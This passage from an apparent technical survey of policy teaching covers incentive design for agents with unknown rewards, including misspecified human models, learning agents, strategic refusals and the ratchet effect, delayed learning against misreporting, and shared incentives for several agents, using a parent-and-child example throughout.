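People also make systematic errors that random noise does not describe. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how far such errors can distort an inferred reward. Their learner assumes a model of human choice and picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the person's true behaviour.

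In their first theorem, Hong and colleagues show that for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every possible reward, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. However, the construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

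Their second theorem excludes such cases by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the logarithm curves, and the average is over the states the person visits. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a better estimate of the reward, though halving the divergence reduces the guaranteed error itself by only about 30%.

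Both sides of this inequality can cause problems in policy teaching. Hard cuts correspond to a model that gives suboptimal actions zero probability, so the divergence is infinite if the agent could make even one mistake. With the Boltzmann model, c may be tiny. For example, if β = 5, the parents offer 4 and x could be anything from 0 to 8, then 2/c is about 39 million. The curve is steep only near the payment at which the child switches, so offers far from that payment provide almost no information about x.

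The theorem also covers mistakes about a person's impatience. If the person's discount factor differs from the assumed one, the divergence is at most proportional to the difference. But this limit is too loose to be useful for the walking child. Mistaking a discount factor of 0.6 for 0.7 gives a limit of about 33, while a model that chose among the five actions at random would never have a divergence above 1.6.

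The experiments are more encouraging. In three grids with traps and a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction, the simulated person either underestimated that chance or was too impatient. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the simulated pilot misjudged the engines or had not finished training. Small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward every time. Hong and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the pad. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect play towards this policy, the inferred reward steadily improved. In each experiment, though, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, while a principal usually has one unknown for every state.

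A principal can also succeed with a wrong model, because it needs only the right offer. For example, the child who values the park at 1 a step and has a discount factor of 0.9 will leave only for a promise of more than 9.67 at home. Parents who assume a discount factor of 0.7 will conclude from the child's refusals that the park is worth 2.3 a step. Both figures are wrong, but together they lead to the same promise of 9.67. The errors stop cancelling when the environment changes. If a gate opens from the park straight to the house, the parents will calculate that 5.67 is enough, but the child will refuse to leave for less than 8.

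### Seeing only part of the policy

A principal may see only part of the agent's policy. Zhang and colleagues covered this case in their 2009 paper on the fixed target. How much harder the problem becomes depends on which part the principal doesn't see.

If the principal sees the agent's whole route from the start but not what it would do elsewhere, the constraints stay linear. Let d′ be the discounted visits along the observed route and Δ̂ the offer. A reward function R fits the observation if and only if there are values V(s) that satisfy

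V(s) ≥ R(s) + Δ̂(s) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) for every state and action

V(start) ≤ d′·(R + Δ̂)

The first line makes V at least the best the agent could do from each state. The second requires the observed route to do equally well. With 16 states and 5 actions, each response adds 81 inequalities and 16 unknowns, which a linear program handles easily. If the principal must estimate the visits from a sample of walks, it should relax the second line by the likely error.

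The problem is harder if part of the route is hidden. Suppose the child can go to the park, worth 0.8, or to a shopping centre with an arcade and a cinema, and the parents see only that the child enters the centre. The arcade might be worth 1 and the cinema 0, or the reverse. But they can't both be worth 0.5, the average of these two explanations, because the child would then have chosen the park. The set of rewards consistent with the child's choice is therefore no longer convex, so the logarithmic limit on the number of rounds does not apply.

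Partial targets, which leave some actions free, cause the same difficulty. If the parents want the child inside the centre and don't mind where, they can prescribe the arcade. The problem is then a linear program again, but they may miss an affordable offer. Or they can use a mixed integer program to choose the free actions.

### Agents that are still learning

A child who has never been to the library may refuse a good offer to go there because they expect to be bored. The parents can infer from the refusal what the child believes, but not what the child would enjoy. The child may change their mind after a few visits, but a method with hard cuts could not remove the constraint it added after the early refusal.

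Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, extend their earlier single-state model to this case. The agent now has to learn its own average rewards too, from the random reward it receives for each action it takes. It can use any learning method, as long as its mistakes become rare enough. After an initial period, the probability that it misses its best action in round t must be at most

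k √(log 2t) / √t

for some constant k. With k = 1, this is 23% in round 100 and about 3% in round 10,000. Dogan and colleagues prove that a simple method satisfies the condition, in which the agent usually picks the action that looks best and sometimes tries one at random.

The condition still allows more than 500 mistakes in the first 10,000 rounds, so the principal can't require a reward function to fit every response. Instead, it uses a linear program to find the one that fits best. This is the reward function under which the agent's choices fell short of the best available actions by the smallest total amount over all past rounds.

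The method also works in the example with two places. Suppose the child with x = 5 refuses 3.1, 4.65 and, by mistake, 5.425, then accepts 5.8125, 5.2 and 5.1. No x fits all six responses, but the total shortfall is smallest, at 0.325, for any x between 5.1 and 5.2, which is close to the true value of 5.

As in the earlier model, the principal learns from random offers, but it now has to make enough of them to outweigh the agent's mistakes. Under the true rewards, the agent's choices can fall short of the best ones by a total of about √(t log t) by round t. Under an estimate that is wrong by b, each random offer adds a shortfall proportional to b³ on average, because the offer exposes the error with probability proportional to b² and by an amount proportional to b. The principal therefore makes nearly t^(3/4) random offers, and the guaranteed error shrinks only about as fast as t^(−1/12).

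Most of the regret comes from the extra amount in the principal's other offers, which is again twice the likely error. Over T rounds, the regret grows no faster than about T^(11/12) √(log T), so the average loss per round shrinks to zero, but very slowly. Ignoring the logarithm, the principal needs 4,096 times as many rounds to halve the guaranteed average loss, compared with four times as many under a bound of √T.

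Research on steering agents whose learning rule is unknown usually assumes that the principal knows their rewards. The principal can then calculate which payments would make the target the best choice, and only has to find out how the agent will learn to choose it. In policy teaching, the principal would have to work out both at once, since a refusal could mean that the payment is too low or that the agent hasn't yet discovered how good the offer is.

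Zhang and Parkes asked in 2008 whether reward shaping, which can speed up an agent's learning, would work for agents with unknown rewards. Potential-based shaping never changes the agent's best policy, so a principal that can pay for moves between states could add it to any offer. But the principal would still have to guess which potentials help this agent learn.

### Refusing a good offer to get a better one

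An agent that plans ahead can refuse an offer it likes because it expects a higher one. For example, a child with x = 1 may know that its parents will offer 3.1, 4.65, 5.425 and 5.8125 before they give up. If an accepted offer stays in place for good, and the child values each round at 0.9 times the one before, accepting the first offer gains it 2.1 a round, worth 21 in total. Refusing the first two offers and accepting the third gains it 4.425 a round, worth 35.8 after allowing for the delay. The parents then pay 5.425 to a child who would have come home for 1.2, and they believe that x is at least 4.65.

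The child still comes home, however, because if it refused all four offers, the parents would stop offering anything. More generally, Zhang and colleagues state that in the 2009 version of the problem, an agent that responds in its own best interest ends up at the target if three conditions hold.

- The principal cares only about reaching the target, and not about what the incentive costs within its limits.
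- The agent prefers any offer to no offer.
- The agent is sufficiently patient.

The target must also be attainable within the limits on incentives. The agent's patience matters because some failed offers may reward it well while they last. An impatient agent might benefit from a run of them even if they end in FAILURE, but a patient one would lose too much afterwards.

Non-negative payments do much to satisfy the second condition, since they can't make the agent worse off. Other changes to the environment may violate it. For example, a user who dislikes every redesign of a website has a reason to behave as if no redesign could work, so that the company gives up.

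The result guarantees nothing about cost except that it stays within the budget. It also no longer applies if the parents keep looking for a cheaper offer after the first success. Suppose the child with x = 5 has accepted 5.425, and the parents try 5.04, planning to return to 5.425 if the child refuses. Accepting would gain the child 0.04 a round from then on, while refusing once would restore its gain of 0.425 a round. The child will refuse unless it values the next round at less than a tenth of this one. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because performing well now would bring them worse terms later.

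The parents could remove the incentive to wait by offering the full 6 at once and never raising it. A child who plans ahead then has no reason to refuse. But this is the largest offer they can make. A single careless refusal of it would also result in FAILURE, so they should repeat the offer before giving up.

### Making it pointless to mislead

*Learning to Lead* accounts for the losses caused by strategic behaviour. In each round, the agent receives a random private type, which affects both sides' rewards. The principal announces how it will respond to each type the agent might report. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not, the principal acts as announced, and the agent then takes an action that the principal can't see. Payment contracts are a special case of this model.

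The agent knows all the rewards, the distribution of types and the principal's algorithm, and it maximises its own discounted total reward. The principal sees only the reports, the outcomes and its own rewards. However, the principal does not discount future rounds, and the method exploits this difference in patience.

The principal delays its use of the agent's responses, so that the agent gains from a misleading response only much later. Suppose the child with x = 5 could gain at most 1 a round by misleading its parents, and again values each round at 0.9 times the one before. If a response affects only offers made at least 30 rounds later, the future gains total less than 0.425 in today's value, so the child would do better to accept 5.425 now. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay has to be more than 500 rounds, and with no discounting, no delay would be long enough.

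Even with a delay, the agent may lie when two responses are worth almost the same to it today, because a tiny future gain can then change which one it chooses. The principal therefore has to allow for small lies, but these matter less as the delay grows. The delay needs to grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

When reports are nearly honest, the principal can learn what each type of agent wants. Scaling an agent's reward or adding a constant to it does not change the agent's reports, so the algorithm describes each type's reward only by its direction, as a set of angles. It finds these angles by a kind of binary search and then works out which ones belong to the same type. The principal then chooses its announcements by being optimistic about its own unknown rewards but cautious about the agent's, so that a small error in the angles does not give the agent a reason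 to lie.

The resulting regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. This guarantee is much stronger than the 2009 one because it limits the principal's total loss. However, the delays work best on an impatient agent, whereas the 2009 result needs an agent patient enough to worry about losing future offers. The new model also has no states that carry over from one round to the next, so it does not cover the child's walk through the grid.

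### Several agents who share one incentive

The linear program from Dufton and Larson finds a common incentive for several agents with known rewards, if one exists. One may not exist even when the principal could teach each agent separately. Suppose the principal has a budget of 6, and one child faces a temptation of 4 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, while another faces the reverse. Ignoring margins and discounting, the principal could teach either child alone with payments that add up to 5. With a common incentive, the principal would have to pay 4 on both days, for a total of 8, which is over the budget.

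The principal may then want to teach as many agents as possible. Dufton and Larson propose testing every subset, from the largest down, until the program finds a solution. This works for small groups, but a group of 20 has about a million subsets.

They also suggest accepting behaviour that is close to the target. The principal can compare how agents move from each state, which states they pass through, or where they spend their time in the long run. It then maximises either the total similarity or the similarity of the worst-performing agent. Finding an exact solution quickly becomes impractical, so they used simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make things worse. On small grids it came within 0.01% of the best possible score, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

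Dufton and Larson left unknown rewards to future work, but the basic search extends to several agents. The principal guesses a reward function for each agent and looks for one incentive that would teach them all. If any agent departs from the target, the principal can rule out the guess for that agent, and therefore the combined guess. The candidates still form a convex set, with one dimension for each state of each agent. For ten children on the four-by-four grid, the volume argument gives a limit of about 2,870 rounds, compared with 287 for one child, but the principal would probably need far fewer because it gets ten responses in every round.

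Sharing an incentive also changes the effect of mistakes and strategic refusals. The common payment must satisfy the child who is hardest to persuade, so one child's refusal can raise the payment for everyone, and the others gain without refusing anything themselves. Sharing also makes a round more likely to contain a mistake. If each of ten children errs in one response out of ten, about 65% of rounds contain at least one mistake, and with hard cuts one mistake is enough to remove the true combination of rewards.
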